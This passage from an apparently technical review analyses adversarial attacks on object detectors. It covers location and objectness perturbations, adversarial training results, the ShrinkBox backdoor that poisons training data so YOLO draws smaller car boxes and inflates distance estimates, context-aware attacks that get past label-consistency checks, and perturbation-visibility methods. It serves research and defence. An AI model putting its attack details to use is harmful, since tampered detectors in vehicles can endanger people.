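| YOLOv4, COCO traffic (Choi and Tian) | 66.1 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 |

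On SSD, either attack removes nearly all of the detector's accuracy. On YOLOv4, the location attack lowers accuracy by only 3 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that most objects kept a correctly labelled box within about a third of a box width of its proper place. The form of the location loss may partly explain the difference, because SSD's loss keeps growing as a box moves away from the object, while YOLOv4's combines the IoU and a relative distance, which both have upper limits. The detectors, datasets and attack settings also differ, so the table is not enough to identify the cause.

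The objectness attack lowers YOLOv4's accuracy the most. Adding the class and location losses made it slightly weaker, leaving an mAP of 24.6% on KITTI and 19.2% on the COCO images. Choi and Tian explain this with a two-dimensional map of altered versions of one image, in which the class and location attacks form separate groups with the objectness attack between them. Such maps can distort distances, and in a similar map by Zhang and Wang the class and location groups overlap. Choi and Tian also offer a simpler explanation, that both the label and the box depend heavily on objectness. In their examples, the objectness attack mainly produced many false boxes, which is of little use to an attacker who wants to move one box.

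### What robust training recovered

The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the detector on altered images with the correct labels and boxes. For each training image, Zhang and Wang generated one class attack and one location attack and kept the one that raised the total loss more. They compared this with training on only one type of attack and with training on attacks against the sum of the two losses. The table gives SSD's resulting mAP on PASCAL VOC, in per cent.

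| Training | Clean | Class attack | Location attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Class attacks only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Location attacks only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| The more damaging of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Training on whichever attack did more damage raised accuracy by 28 percentage points under the class attack and 32 under the location attack, but lowered it by 24 points on clean images. Training on attacks against the summed loss gave the lowest accuracy on clean images and under the class attack, which Zhang and Wang attribute to conflicting gradients. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) similarly reports that training against the total loss worked no better than training against the class loss alone, and its method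 also generates both attacks and keeps only one. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) instead attributes the problem to the losses having no upper limit, which lets one grow large enough to dominate the other.

In the table, training on class attacks protected SSD better against location attacks than training on location attacks did, with an mAP of 32.2% compared with 26.5%. Training on location attacks also protected it better against class attacks than training on class attacks did, though by a smaller margin. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong conflict between the two losses. The two attacks seem to exploit many of the same weaknesses in the image features that both outputs share.

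Dong and colleagues studied a different conflict, between learning from clean images and learning from altered ones. Their detector, RobustDet, includes a classifier that detects whether an image has been altered and adjusts the network's filters accordingly. On PASCAL VOC, the version that performed best under attack reached an mAP of 45.9% against the class attack and 49.1% against the location attack, and lost only 2.7 points on clean images. On COCO, the mAP under attack was only about 20%. These attacks maximise only the detector's own losses, so an attack designed to mislead the classifier as well might do more damage. Dong and colleagues also found that attacks degraded boxes less than labels in robustly trained detectors, which is further evidence that coordinates are harder to disturb.

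Choi and Tian found that objectness matters for defence too. Under an objectness attack with a budget of 4 levels, standard YOLOv4 had an mAP of 28.4% on KITTI. Training with Zhang and Wang's method raised it to 36.1%, and training on objectness attacks raised it to 49.4%. On the COCO traffic images, the best method trained on whichever of the three attacks was most damaging. It raised the mAP from 22.2% to 34.8%, only slightly above the 33.3% with Zhang and Wang's method.

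All these tests use untargeted attacks and measure mAP, so they don't show whether a robustly trained detector would also resist an attacker trying to move one box to a chosen place.

### ShrinkBox: smaller boxes through tampered training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can control a box's size more precisely. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) plants a backdoor that makes YOLO detectors draw smaller boxes around cars when a trigger is in the image. The label stays correct, and without the trigger the detector behaves almost normally. A second network uses the box to estimate each car's distance. The attack aims to add 5 metres to that estimate, which could delay a collision warning.

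When the researchers poisoned 4% of the eligible cars in the training data (about 590 of the 35,450 labelled objects), the attack on YOLOv9m, a medium-sized detector, succeeded on 96% of the detections they counted. With 50% of the eligible cars poisoned, the average distance error on images with the trigger rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. Larger models learned the backdoor more easily. With 1% poisoned, the success rate was 31.3% for the smallest YOLOv10 model tested and 87.3% for the largest.

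The success rate has a generous definition. At the setting that produced the 96% figure, a box counts as successfully shrunk if its height is closer to the attacker's value than to the true one. If the true height is 100 pixels and the attacker wants 80, a height of 89 is enough. The rate also includes only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.6 with the attacker's intended box, so a missing or badly misplaced box does not count as a failure. The distance error is better evidence of control because it is close to the 5 metres that Shahzad and colleagues intended.

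Standard accuracy scores can miss such an attack. If the estimated distance is inversely proportional to the box's height, a car 20 metres away seems to be 25 metres away when its box has 80% of the true height. With the proportions unchanged, the smaller box has 64% of the true area, so its IoU is 0.64 and it still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5. For a car at a distance of $d$ metres, the IoU is

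$$\text{IoU} = \left(\frac{d}{d+5}\right)^2$$

This falls below 0.5 only for cars closer than about 12 metres. Stricter thresholds would expose more of the smaller boxes, but only if the evaluation includes images with the trigger and compares the output with the true boxes. Shahzad and colleagues compared the output with the shrunken boxes, which is why the mAP hardly changed in the more heavily poisoned models.

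ShrinkBox shows that a detector can report a confident, correctly labelled box of the wrong size. As with backdoors that create false objects, this is no evidence that a small perturbation could do the same. Training adjusted about 20 million weights in YOLOv9m until the trigger produced smaller boxes, and every poisoned example specified the exact box to learn. An attacker who can change only the input has to work with weights already trained to place boxes correctly.

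The backdoor is also less flexible than computing a new perturbation for each image, which lets the attacker choose a different target box every time. The detector learns one rule during training, so the attacker cannot later use the same trigger to enlarge a box or move it left.

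## Changing several objects together so that the scene stays plausible

A false label can reveal an attack if it doesn't fit the rest of the scene. Suppose a detector finds a person, a pedestrian crossing and a stop sign, and an attacker turns the crossing into a boat. Boats rarely appear next to stop signs, so software that compares the labels could flag the attack. The attacker can avoid this by also relabelling the stop sign, for example as water. Changing several objects might also help an attack transfer to other detectors, because detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it.

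### How detectors use context

Detectors learn from photographs in which most objects appear alongside things they are usually found with. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, says this context makes detection more accurate but complicates it when an object is out of place. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes two resulting errors. A detector may give a high score to an object that is absent from a scene where it usually appears, or it may ignore a real object on an unusual background.

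*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measured how background affects five detectors by taking COCO photographs with a single object and replacing everything around it with another natural scene. The new backgrounds mostly made detectors miss the object rather than mislabel it. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while the number of false detections fell by 33% to 61%.

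To measure how well an object $o$ fits a type of scene $p$, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

Here $P(o,p)$ is the share of images that show the object in that type of scene. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the object and scene type occur together as often as chance would predict. If an object appears in 10% of images, a scene type in 5%, and both together in 2%, the score is 2/5.64, or about 0.35. A pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria and −0.18 in a zen garden.

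Detection suffered less when objects fit the scene moderately well than when they fit it best or worst. The share of objects with at least one well-placed candidate box fell by 3.6% in the middle fifth of fit scores, compared with 22.5% in the lowest fifth and 9.9% in the highest. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that an object pasted into a typical scene may violate more detailed expectations, such as its usual size or lighting. They found a weaker version of the same pattern in unaltered photographs, so pasting cannot be the whole explanation.

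Confidence fell by only 3.3% where a candidate box remained, even with the worst-fitting backgrounds. An attacker who imposes a label that does not fit the scene may therefore risk losing the box, as sometimes happened with Pick-Object-Attack. This evidence is indirect because the experiments changed real backgrounds, not the labels of neighbouring objects.

### Checking whether the labels fit together

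The simplest consistency check uses only pairs of labels. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022), Cai, Rane and colleagues count how often each pair of labels appears together in the training images. A list of detections passes if every pair in it has appeared together at least once. A list with both a boat and a stop sign fails because no training image contains both.

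This rule is easy to satisfy. In Cai and colleagues' table of pairs for PASCAL VOC, "person" appears with all 20 classes. An attacker who relabels every other object as a person would therefore pass the check with any target label. Every class also appears with itself, so giving all the objects the same label works too.

The defender can require each pair to have appeared together more often, but a stricter rule flags more genuine photographs. Among 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO images, Zlotnikov and colleagues found that the middle fifth had scores of about −0.02, so about half of the objects were in scenes where they appear less often than chance would predict. These scores compare objects with scenes rather than with other objects, but they show that mildly unusual combinations are common.

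In *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) developed a check that learns from whole lists of objects. It divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and turns each detection into a "word" that combines its label and grid cell, which gives 180 possible words for the 20 VOC classes. The check then hides one word at a time, and a language model trained on the true labels of ordinary photographs predicts it from the others. The image's score is the lowest probability the model gives to any detected word, and a low score suggests an attack.

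The table shows how well this score separates clean images from altered ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen clean image scores higher than a randomly chosen altered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Dataset and detector | Mislabelling | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC, YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
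| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The check barely detects vanishing attacks on COCO, where images contain more objects and the remaining ones still make sense together when one is missing. SCEME, an earlier check by the same group, did better on VOC, with AUCs of 0.93 for mislabelling and 0.95 for vanishing. SCEME compares internal features of Faster R-CNN's proposals with those typical of each class, so it doesn't work with one-stage detectors such as YOLO.

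Neither the pair rule nor the language model can catch a false label that suits the scene. Yin and colleagues found that their check missed a bus relabelled as a car. They argue that such errors do less harm, since a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car is still unlikely to hit it. But some plausible errors could be dangerous, such as a red traffic light relabelled as green, because either colour fits a junction.

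An attacker can also target the check itself. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, tested attacks designed to fool both Faster R-CNN and SCEME. On VOC, the share of mislabelling attacks that fooled the detector fell from 97% to 89%, but the share of those successful attacks that passed the check rose from 20% to 91%. The check was already sensitive enough to raise a false alarm on one in ten clean images, which would mean about three false alarms per second for a camera recording 30 frames per second.

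Fooling the detector and the check at the same time was harder when the image contained more objects. *Out-of-the-box* similarly found that attacks without access to a detector's internals were much harder in scenes with several detected objects.

### Helper objects and phantom objects

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses context to attack detectors that have no explicit consistency check. The attacker chooses one object to relabel, called the victim, and a target label that does not already appear in the image. The attack plan can also change the labels of other objects, called helpers. If the image has too few objects to serve as helpers, the plan adds phantom objects that are not in the photograph.

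Three tables, which Cai and colleagues call graphs, guide the choice. The co-occurrence graph contains the probability of finding class $j$ with class $i$, estimated from the number of times $n_{ij}$ the two appear together in annotated images:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

The attack draws each helper's label at random from the row for the target label. On VOC, the row for "dining table" gives "chair" a probability of 46%, "person" 34%, "bottle" 8%, and "potted plant" and a second "dining table" 4% each. The probabilities are not symmetric, and the row for "chair" gives "dining table" only 13%. Some rows strongly favor one label. When the target label is "sheep", the helper's label is also "sheep" in 86% of cases.

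Each helper object is drawn based only on the target label, so two helpers can be plausible alongside the target but not alongside each other. Cai and colleagues accept this simplification because estimating the probabilities of whole combinations would require much more data.

The attack uses the distance graph to decide where to put a phantom object and the size graph to decide how large to make it. The distance graph records how far apart the centres of objects from two classes usually are, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. The size graph records the usual height and width of one class when the other is present, also relative to the diagonal. The attack uses the averages. Suppose chairs are on average 0.2 diagonals from a table. In an image of 800 × 600 pixels, whose diagonal is 1,000 pixels, the centre of the phantom chair would be 200 pixels from the centre of the false table. The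 distance graph does not specify a direction, so the chair could be above the table or beside it.

The attacker computes the perturbation from a weighted sum of TOG's losses on two surrogate detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. The first attempt changes only the victim. The attacker sends the altered image to the unknown detector and reads the labels and boxes it returns. If the victim does not have the target label, the attacker adds a helper to the plan, computes a new perturbation and tries again.

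The experiments allowed up to five helpers and used two to six queries per image. The attacker uses the answers only to decide when to stop, whereas many black-box attacks use hundreds or thousands of queries to estimate gradients.

### How much of the gain comes from context

Cai and colleagues tested the attack on 500 VOC images and 500 COCO images, each with two to six objects. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the target label on a box whose IoU with the victim was above 0.3. They compared their attack with one that changed only the victim and with a control that gave helpers random labels and positions. The table shows the success rates on VOC in per cent, with a budget of 30 levels.

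| Detector | Victim only | Random helpers | Context-aware helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 70.6 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 70.4 | 82.6 | 88.0 |
| RetinaNet | 29.8 | 37.8 | 42.0 |
| Libra R-CNN | 28.6 | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| FoveaBox | 41.6 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| FreeAnchor | 48.0 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| DETR | 20.4 | 34.4 | 40.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 38.6 | 52.8 | 59.0 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on context. On DETR, random helpers raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, and context-aware helpers added less than 6 more. Across the six unseen detectors, random helpers accounted for about 70% of the average gain. On COCO, the proportion was similar, and random helpers did slightly better than context-aware ones against FreeAnchor (47.8% versus 46.2%).

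Context probably helps a little, since the context-aware plans did better on all six unseen detectors on VOC. With 500 images, though, chance could explain part of a 6-point difference on a single detector. The control randomises both labels and positions, so it does not show which of the two matters.

The comparison also unfairly favors both kinds of helper, because the attack on the victim alone gets one attempt, while the attacks with helpers can try again after each failure. Every new perturbation has its own chance of transferring, even if the helpers contribute nothing. On DETR, five further attempts, each with about a 4% chance of success, would be enough to raise the success rate from 20.4% to 34.4%. A fairer baseline would attack only the victim up to six times from different random starting points.

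Success rates rose most with the first few helper objects and levelled off at four or five. This fits either explanation, because later helpers share the same perturbation budget and later attempts involve only the most difficult images.

An attacker who doesn't know the detector's training images can estimate which objects usually appear together from another dataset of everyday photographs, because the co-occurrence tables from VOC and COCO have an average correlation of 0.90 for the classes they share.

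### A single attempt against a consistency check

In the zero-query version of the attack, the attacker submits one image without any feedback from the detector. The detector also applies the pair rule, so the attack succeeds only if the victim object gets the target label and the whole list of labels passes the rule. Cai and colleagues relabel all the objects at once, choosing labels that have appeared with the target label.

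When several plans are possible, the attacker chooses among them using a table of how often each label can be turned into each other label on the surrogate detector. Building this table takes many measurements, because the attacker has to test every ordered pair of different classes (380 in VOC and 6,320 in COCO) and repeat the tests for each surrogate and each budget.

The success rates below are for 500 VOC images with a budget of 30 levels. The surrogate is Faster R-CNN, and the other three detectors are unknown to the attacker.

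| Attack plan | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, no queries | 35.4% | 27.4% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| Victim only, no queries | 66.2% | 34.2% | 35.0% | 37.8% |
| Plausible labels, no queries | 91.6% | 46.0% | 57.0% | 52.2% |
| Plausible labels chosen with the success table, no queries | 93.0% | 49.2% | 57.2% | 54.0% |
| Helpers added one by one, up to three queries | 86.2% | 54.8% | 62.0% | 61.2% |
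| Helpers added one by one, up to five queries | 96.2% | 61.2% | 71.0% | 70.6% |

With the check, random labels do worse than changing only the victim, the opposite of the result without it. The check is the likely reason, because on Faster R-CNN the success rate with random labels stayed between 34% and 37% at every perturbation budget from 20 to 50 levels. The detector probably reported many of the requested labels, which then failed the check.

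Plausible labels raised the success rate on the unseen detectors by 12 to 22 percentage points, compared with changing only the victim. This gain comes from a single attempt, so retries cannot explain it. However, an attack counts as a success only if the victim receives its label and the attack passes the check, and Cai and colleagues do not report how often the victim received its label whether or not the attack passed. The results therefore show that plausible plans get past this defence, but not that they make the label easier to impose.

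The success table improves transfer only slightly, by at most about 3 percentage points in these results. At a budget of 10 levels, it raised transfer from 21–24% to 23–28%. Success on a surrogate is evidently only a rough guide to which label changes will transfer.

The published procedure checks that each helper's label has appeared with the target, but not that the helpers have appeared with one another, although the defender's rule requires both. If the target is "person", the plan could contain a sheep and a sofa, which both appear with people in VOC but rarely or never with each other. The plan also gives the target label to any other object that overlaps the victim with an IoU of 0.3 or more, because different labels on overlapping objects interfered with each other. NMS might then merge the two objects into one detection, so the attacker may lose control of the number of objects.

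Cai and colleagues also assume that the attacker and defender use the same record of which labels appear together. They point out that this is rarely true in practice and suggest testing the attack against defenders who use different labels or other kinds of context, such as object size and position.

### GLOW: requests without a chosen victim

GLOW, by Bao and colleagues, accounts for the layout of the whole scene and accepts three kinds of request. The first is to give a particular object a new label. The second is to make the detector output a certain class, such as a traffic light, without specifying which object should be relabeled. The third is to make it output a certain number of objects of a class, two in the experiments.

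For the second and third requests, GLOW has to decide which objects to relabel. It learns where each class usually appears and how large it is from the annotated COCO training images, measuring each box's centre, height and width relative to the size of the image. GLOW fits five bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the boxes of each class, and scores a possible box $x$ for class $p$ by their weighted density:

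$$w_p(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{q=1}^{5} \pi^p_q \, \mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\, \mu^p_q, \Sigma^p_q\right)$$

Here $\mu^p_q$ is the centre of distribution $q$, $\Sigma^p_q$ describes its spread, and $\pi^p_q$ is its weight. Using several distributions lets a class have more than one typical size and position. Cars, for example, can be large and low in the image or small and near the horizon. For a traffic light, small boxes in the upper part of the image score highest. GLOW relabels the existing detection with the highest score, or the top two if the request is for two objects.

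Next, GLOW chooses labels for all the other objects by finding a real photograph with a similar layout. It considers only annotated images that contain the target class and gives each a score:

$$s = s_1 - \lambda s_2$$

The first term, $s_1$, is the IoU between the victim's box and the best-matching object of the target class in the annotated image. The second, $s_2$, measures how poorly the remaining boxes match. GLOW calculates it by pairing the boxes in the two images one to one to minimize the total mismatch. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

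GLOW takes the highest-scoring image that matches more than 95% of the victim image's objects and copies its labels. If the victim image shows a person beside two small objects, and the best match for "dog" is a photograph of a dog beside two chairs, the person's target label becomes "dog" and the small objects' target labels become "chair". The attack then computes the perturbation with TOG.

The paper's formula for the mismatch probably contains an error. It adds a distance, which is smaller for a better match, to an overlap score, which is larger for a better match, and then maximises the sum. The text describes finding the smallest mismatch, which would require reversing the sign of the overlap score.

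### How well GLOW meets its requests

The table shows GLOW's results on 3,792 COCO images with a budget of 30 levels. The attacker computes the perturbation on Faster R-CNN and then tries it on DETR without any queries. Each cell gives three success rates, for target labels that are distant, intermediate and close in meaning to the objects in the image.

| Request | What counts as success | White-box, Faster R-CNN | Transfer to DETR |
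|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel a given object | Chosen label on the object, labels pass the pair rule | 85%, 87%, 89% | 21%, 30%, 35% |
| Relabel a given object | The same, and the layout resembles a real image | 20%, 22%, 21% | 2%, 3%, 4% |
| Show a class | Chosen label on the selected object in a plausible position, labels pass the pair rule | 64%, 67%, 69% | 17%, 22%, 29% |
| Show two objects of a class | The same for both objects, and the right number of objects | 48%, 52%, 53% | 2%, 4%, 4% |

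Relabelling a given object usually works when the attacker has access to the model, and the attack transfers to other models in about a fifth to a third of cases. The request for two objects succeeds about half the time on Faster R-CNN but almost never on DETR.

The single-object rates help to explain why transfer becomes much less reliable when the attacker specifies more than one object. A perturbation gives one object the requested class in 17% to 29% of transfer attempts. If two objects succeeded independently, both would succeed in 3% to 8% of attempts. The measured rate is somewhat lower, at 2% to 4%, but the detector must also report no extra objects of that class. On Faster R-CNN, the same calculation gives 41% to 48%, slightly below the measured rates, so successes on the two objects seem to be correlated.

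Bao and colleagues included a control that gives every object in the image the target label. For the first request, it succeeded in 89% to 91% of white-box attempts on COCO and 21% to 38% of transfer attempts, matching or slightly exceeding GLOW's rates. The rates therefore do not show that GLOW's layout matching makes a label easier to impose. An image in which every object is labeled a sheep passes the pair rule, since sheep often appear with other sheep.

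The ranking was different on VOC, where TOG, which left the other labels unchanged, did better than both GLOW and this control in white-box tests. GLOW beat the control by 79% to 75% for close labels and by 61% to 52% for distant ones.

GLOW's advantage appears when the test includes the layout. Its success rate on COCO for distant labels was then 20%, compared with 18% for the control and 9% for the attack with helper objects. However, the test favours GLOW because it measures whether the output resembles an annotated image, and GLOW builds its plan by copying one. Human judgements are more independent evidence. In one comparison on VOC, people preferred GLOW's output to TOG's 78% of the time.

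Even the success rates that include position allow large errors. The first request requires only an IoU above 0.3, so by the formula for sideways shifts, a box could be off by 54% of its width and still count. The test for a plausible position is also lenient and rejects only very unusual boxes. It requires a density score above 0.02, but every box would score 0.2 if boxes were spread evenly over all possible positions and sizes.

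GLOW only relabels existing detections, so an attacker using a "show a class" request can ask for a traffic light but cannot choose its coordinates. If the image has no detections, there is nothing to relabel.

### Labels that do not belong in the scene

GLOW's results also help explain why distant labels are harder to impose. When TOG changed only the victim on COCO, its white-box success rate was 23 points lower for distant labels than for close ones. The gap was 4 points for GLOW and 2 points for the control that gave every object the same label. This suggests that many of TOG's failures came from the pair rule rather than the detector. Alternatively, relabelling everything may make the attack easier, because the perturbation no longer has to preserve the other labels.

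Neither explanation accounts for the results on DETR, where the gap between close and distant labels was 15 points for TOG, 14 for GLOW and 17 for the same-label control. Changing the rest of the scene raised the success rates but did not make distant labels transfer as well as close ones. On VOC, GLOW also had an 18-point gap in white-box tests, where the perturbation had to fool Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together. Distant labels therefore seem hardest when a perturbation must work on more than one detector.

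This could be because detectors confuse similar classes in similar ways. A change that makes a cow look slightly more like a horse may work on many networks, while one that gets the cow labeled a sofa may depend on peculiarities of the network used to compute the change. Bao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their measure of distance is not well suited to testing it. They average the distance between the target label and all the objects in the image, so the result reflects the scene more than the victim. In a photograph of a bus surrounded by dogs, "cat" might count as a close label for the bus.

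A better experiment would separately vary how much the target class resembles the victim and how well it fits the other objects. The success table in the zero-query attack already measures resemblance for each pair of classes, and the co-occurrence graph measures fit.

### Defences that look beyond the list of labels

A plan that relabels the whole scene defeats defences that only check whether the labels fit together. More recent defences also look for other signs of tampering. *AEGIS* (2026) tests whether the content makes sense and also measures how unstable and how uncertain the model's predictions are. A perturbation that produces a plausible list of labels could still be detected if it makes the predictions unstable or uncertain.

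*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* uses context to detect backdoors by comparing how confident detectors are about objects and backdoor triggers on different backgrounds. The method is meant to detect triggers that create false objects or hide real ones, without training data or knowledge of the attack. Because it targets backdoors, its results do not show how well it would detect a perturbation computed for a single image.

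*VALD* (2026) protects models that answer questions about images, not object detectors. It transforms the image in several ways that should preserve its content, then keeps what the model's answers have in common. This fails if the model makes the same error on most of the transformed versions. In one noisy picture of two motorcycles, the model reported a third motorcycle for most versions, and the final description included it.

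A similar defence for detectors would need carefully chosen transformations. Pick-Object-Attack's targeted perturbations usually still worked after the image was enlarged but not after it was shrunk, so a defence that compared only enlarged copies would often have got the same false label from each.

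## Keeping the perturbation hard to see

Relabelling a whole scene can get an attack past a consistency check, but a person may still notice the change to the image. An attacker can keep the change small by capping how far each pixel value may move, or by adding a penalty for visible differences to the attack loss. GLOW and the attack with helper objects both used a cap of 30 levels.

### A cap or a penalty

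With a cap, the attacker minimises the attack loss $\mathcal{L}$ over all perturbations $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Capping the size of the perturbation is still the usual formulation for detectors. Lébé and colleagues state it in general form, and the benchmark *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses a cap of 8 levels. A cap is easy to enforce by clipping the perturbation after each step, but it may rule out every perturbation that produces the chosen output. The loss also doesn't favor perturbations smaller than the cap.

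With a penalty, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the attack loss and a measure of visible difference $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}(x+\delta) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta)$$

The weights are hard to choose. Suppose a change of $r$ levels lowers the attack loss by $r$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda r^2/2$, and the detector gives the chosen output once $r$ reaches 6. The total, $-r + \lambda r^2/2$, is lowest at $r = 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1/4$, the optimisation settles at 4 levels and the attack fails, while with $\lambda = 1/12$ it settles at 12 levels, twice the change needed. The best weight, 1/6, applies only to this image, so some attacks on classifiers run the optimisation many times to search for the weight.

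An attack can also adjust the weights as it runs. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) sets a limit on structural similarity (described below) and raises the weight of any part of the limit that the current image violates. Because the problem is not convex, this method is not guaranteed to find a solution either.

### A penalty that steers changes towards objects

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents LGP, an attack on detectors that limits the perturbation's visibility with a penalty instead of a cap. LGP weights the attack loss at 1.0 and the visibility penalty at 0.1, and it uses the same settings for nearly all detectors and images.

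LGP first selects up to ten candidates for each object, five with the highest IoU and five with the highest scores. At every iteration, it matches them to the detector's current candidates, which addresses the problem of shifting candidates that DAG faced. For each candidate box $b$ with width $w$, height $h$ and centre $o$, it then lowers three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}} = d(w, \zeta w) + d(h, \zeta h) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \text{IoU}(b, b^{gt}) - d(o, o^{gt}) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -z_{\text{bg}}$$

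Here $b^{gt}$ is the object's true box and $o^{gt}$ its centre, $z_{\text{bg}}$ is the candidate's score for "background", and $d$ is a distance that grows quadratically for small differences and linearly for large ones. On COCO, $\zeta$ is 0.1, so the shape loss pulls each box towards a tenth of its size. The location loss pushes the box away from the object, and the class loss turns its label into "background". All three losses aim to hide the object.

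The visibility penalty depends on where a pixel is. Within a region 1.5 times the size of an object's box, LGP multiplies the change by a weight proportional to the pixel's distance from the object's centre:

$$H(x,y) = \eta \sqrt{\frac{(x-x_c)^2 + (y-y_c)^2}{w^2+h^2}}$$

With the scaling factor $\eta$ at 1, the weight is 0 at the centre of the object's box, 0.5 at its corners and 1 outside it. Changes near the middle of an object are therefore barely penalised, while changes to the background are penalised in full. The low weights apply only to objects that the attack has not yet hidden.

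LGP discourages changes to the background without forbidding them. When Li and colleagues added a strict mask that allowed changes only on objects, the mAP of Oriented R-CNN, a detector for aerial photographs, rose from 4.0% to 19.0% under LGP and from 10.0% to 54.4% under a standard gradient attack. Detectors evidently use pixels outside the box, so an attack that can't change those pixels is much weaker.

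### Strength and visibility of LGP

Li and colleagues measured visibility with automatic scores. One was PSNR-B, a variant of the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) that also penalises blocky artefacts. PSNR is $20\log_{10}(255/\text{RMS})$, where RMS is the root mean square change in pixel levels, so higher values mean smaller changes. Another was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a network's features for the set of altered images with those for the originals; lower is better. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN on COCO, where the mAP on clean images was 51.0% at an IoU of 0.5.

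| Attack | Cap (levels) | mAP | PSNR-B | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on box positions | 2 | 14.3% | 42.0 | n/a |
| Gradient attack on box positions | 8 | 2.4% | 34.4 | 5.12 |
| DAG | 8 | 3.3% | 40.0 | 4.56 |
| TOG, vanishing | 16 | 3.3% | 39.2 | 1.70 |
| LGP, 50 iterations | none | 1.5% | 40.7 | 1.96 |
| LGP, 150 iterations | none | 1.5% | 43.6 | 1.00 |

A PSNR-B of 40.7 means the RMS change is at most about 2.4 levels, and a PSNR-B of 34.4 means it is at most about 4.9. With 150 iterations, LGP beat every other attack in the table on all three measures. The result was less clear on RepPoints, a one-stage detector, where the attack from *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* lowered the mAP to 2.4%, compared with 5.0% for LGP, at nearly the same PSNR-B and in less than half the time.

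These scores average over the image, so they can understate how visible a concentrated change is. If all of a perturbation falls within a quarter of the image, the RMS change there is twice the RMS change over the whole image. LGP concentrates its changes on objects, where people tend to look. Li and colleagues do not report the largest change to any pixel.

The choice of losses in LGP also affects both the attack's strength and its visibility. With the class loss alone, the mAP on Faster R-CNN fell to 10.2%. Adding the shape loss lowered it to 4.4%, and adding the location loss lowered it to 2.4%, but the FID nearly doubled from 0.62 to 1.20. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger changes to the image. The three losses have equal nominal weights, but the formula sums the class losses over the candidates and averages the shape and location losses. With an average of 34 candidates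 per image on Faster R-CNN, each class loss counts 34 times as much as its nominal weight suggests.

Replacing the penalty with clipping, as in TOG, improved both results, to an mAP of 1.1% and a PSNR-B of 42.3. The penalty lets the attacker control where the changes go, but this comparison does not show that it hides them better than clipping. Li and colleagues distinguish controllability from imperceptibility. They also found that less visible perturbations tended to transfer less well to other detectors.

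### Adapting LGP to chosen labels and boxes

The tests measure how well LGP hides objects, so they give no success rate for a chosen label or position. LGP's method of tracking candidates and its joint objective would work for either goal. To impose a label, an attacker could replace "background" with the chosen class in the class loss. To keep the relabelled box in place, the attacker would also have to change the shape and location losses, because they push the box away from the object.

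To force a chosen box, the attacker would need a fixed target width, height and centre. LGP's shape loss sets the target size only as a fraction of the box's current size, and its location loss rewards any move away from the object. To fabricate an object, the attacker would also have to centre the low-penalty region on the empty spot where the new box should appear.

Li and colleagues argue that hiding an object reduces the conflict between the losses because they then serve the same goal. An attack that forces a chosen label onto a moved box lacks this advantage. It has to lower the old label's score and move the box while keeping the box's confidence high, so the balance of losses that works for hiding may not work for this attack.

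### Stopping at a set distortion

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, which they published in 2025, controlled visibility with a stopping rule. Their attack raises the detector's total loss and changes only pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently reports:

$$I'_{i} = I'_{i-1} + \lambda \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I'_{i-1}} \cdot M$$

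Here $I'_i$ is the image after step $i$, $\lambda$ is the step size and $M$ is the mask formed by the boxes. Unlike TOG, the attack keeps the gradient's magnitude, so pixels with more influence change more. The attacker chooses to control either the distortion or the success rate, and the attack stops when that quantity reaches a set level. It also stops if no boxes remain or it reaches the iteration limit.

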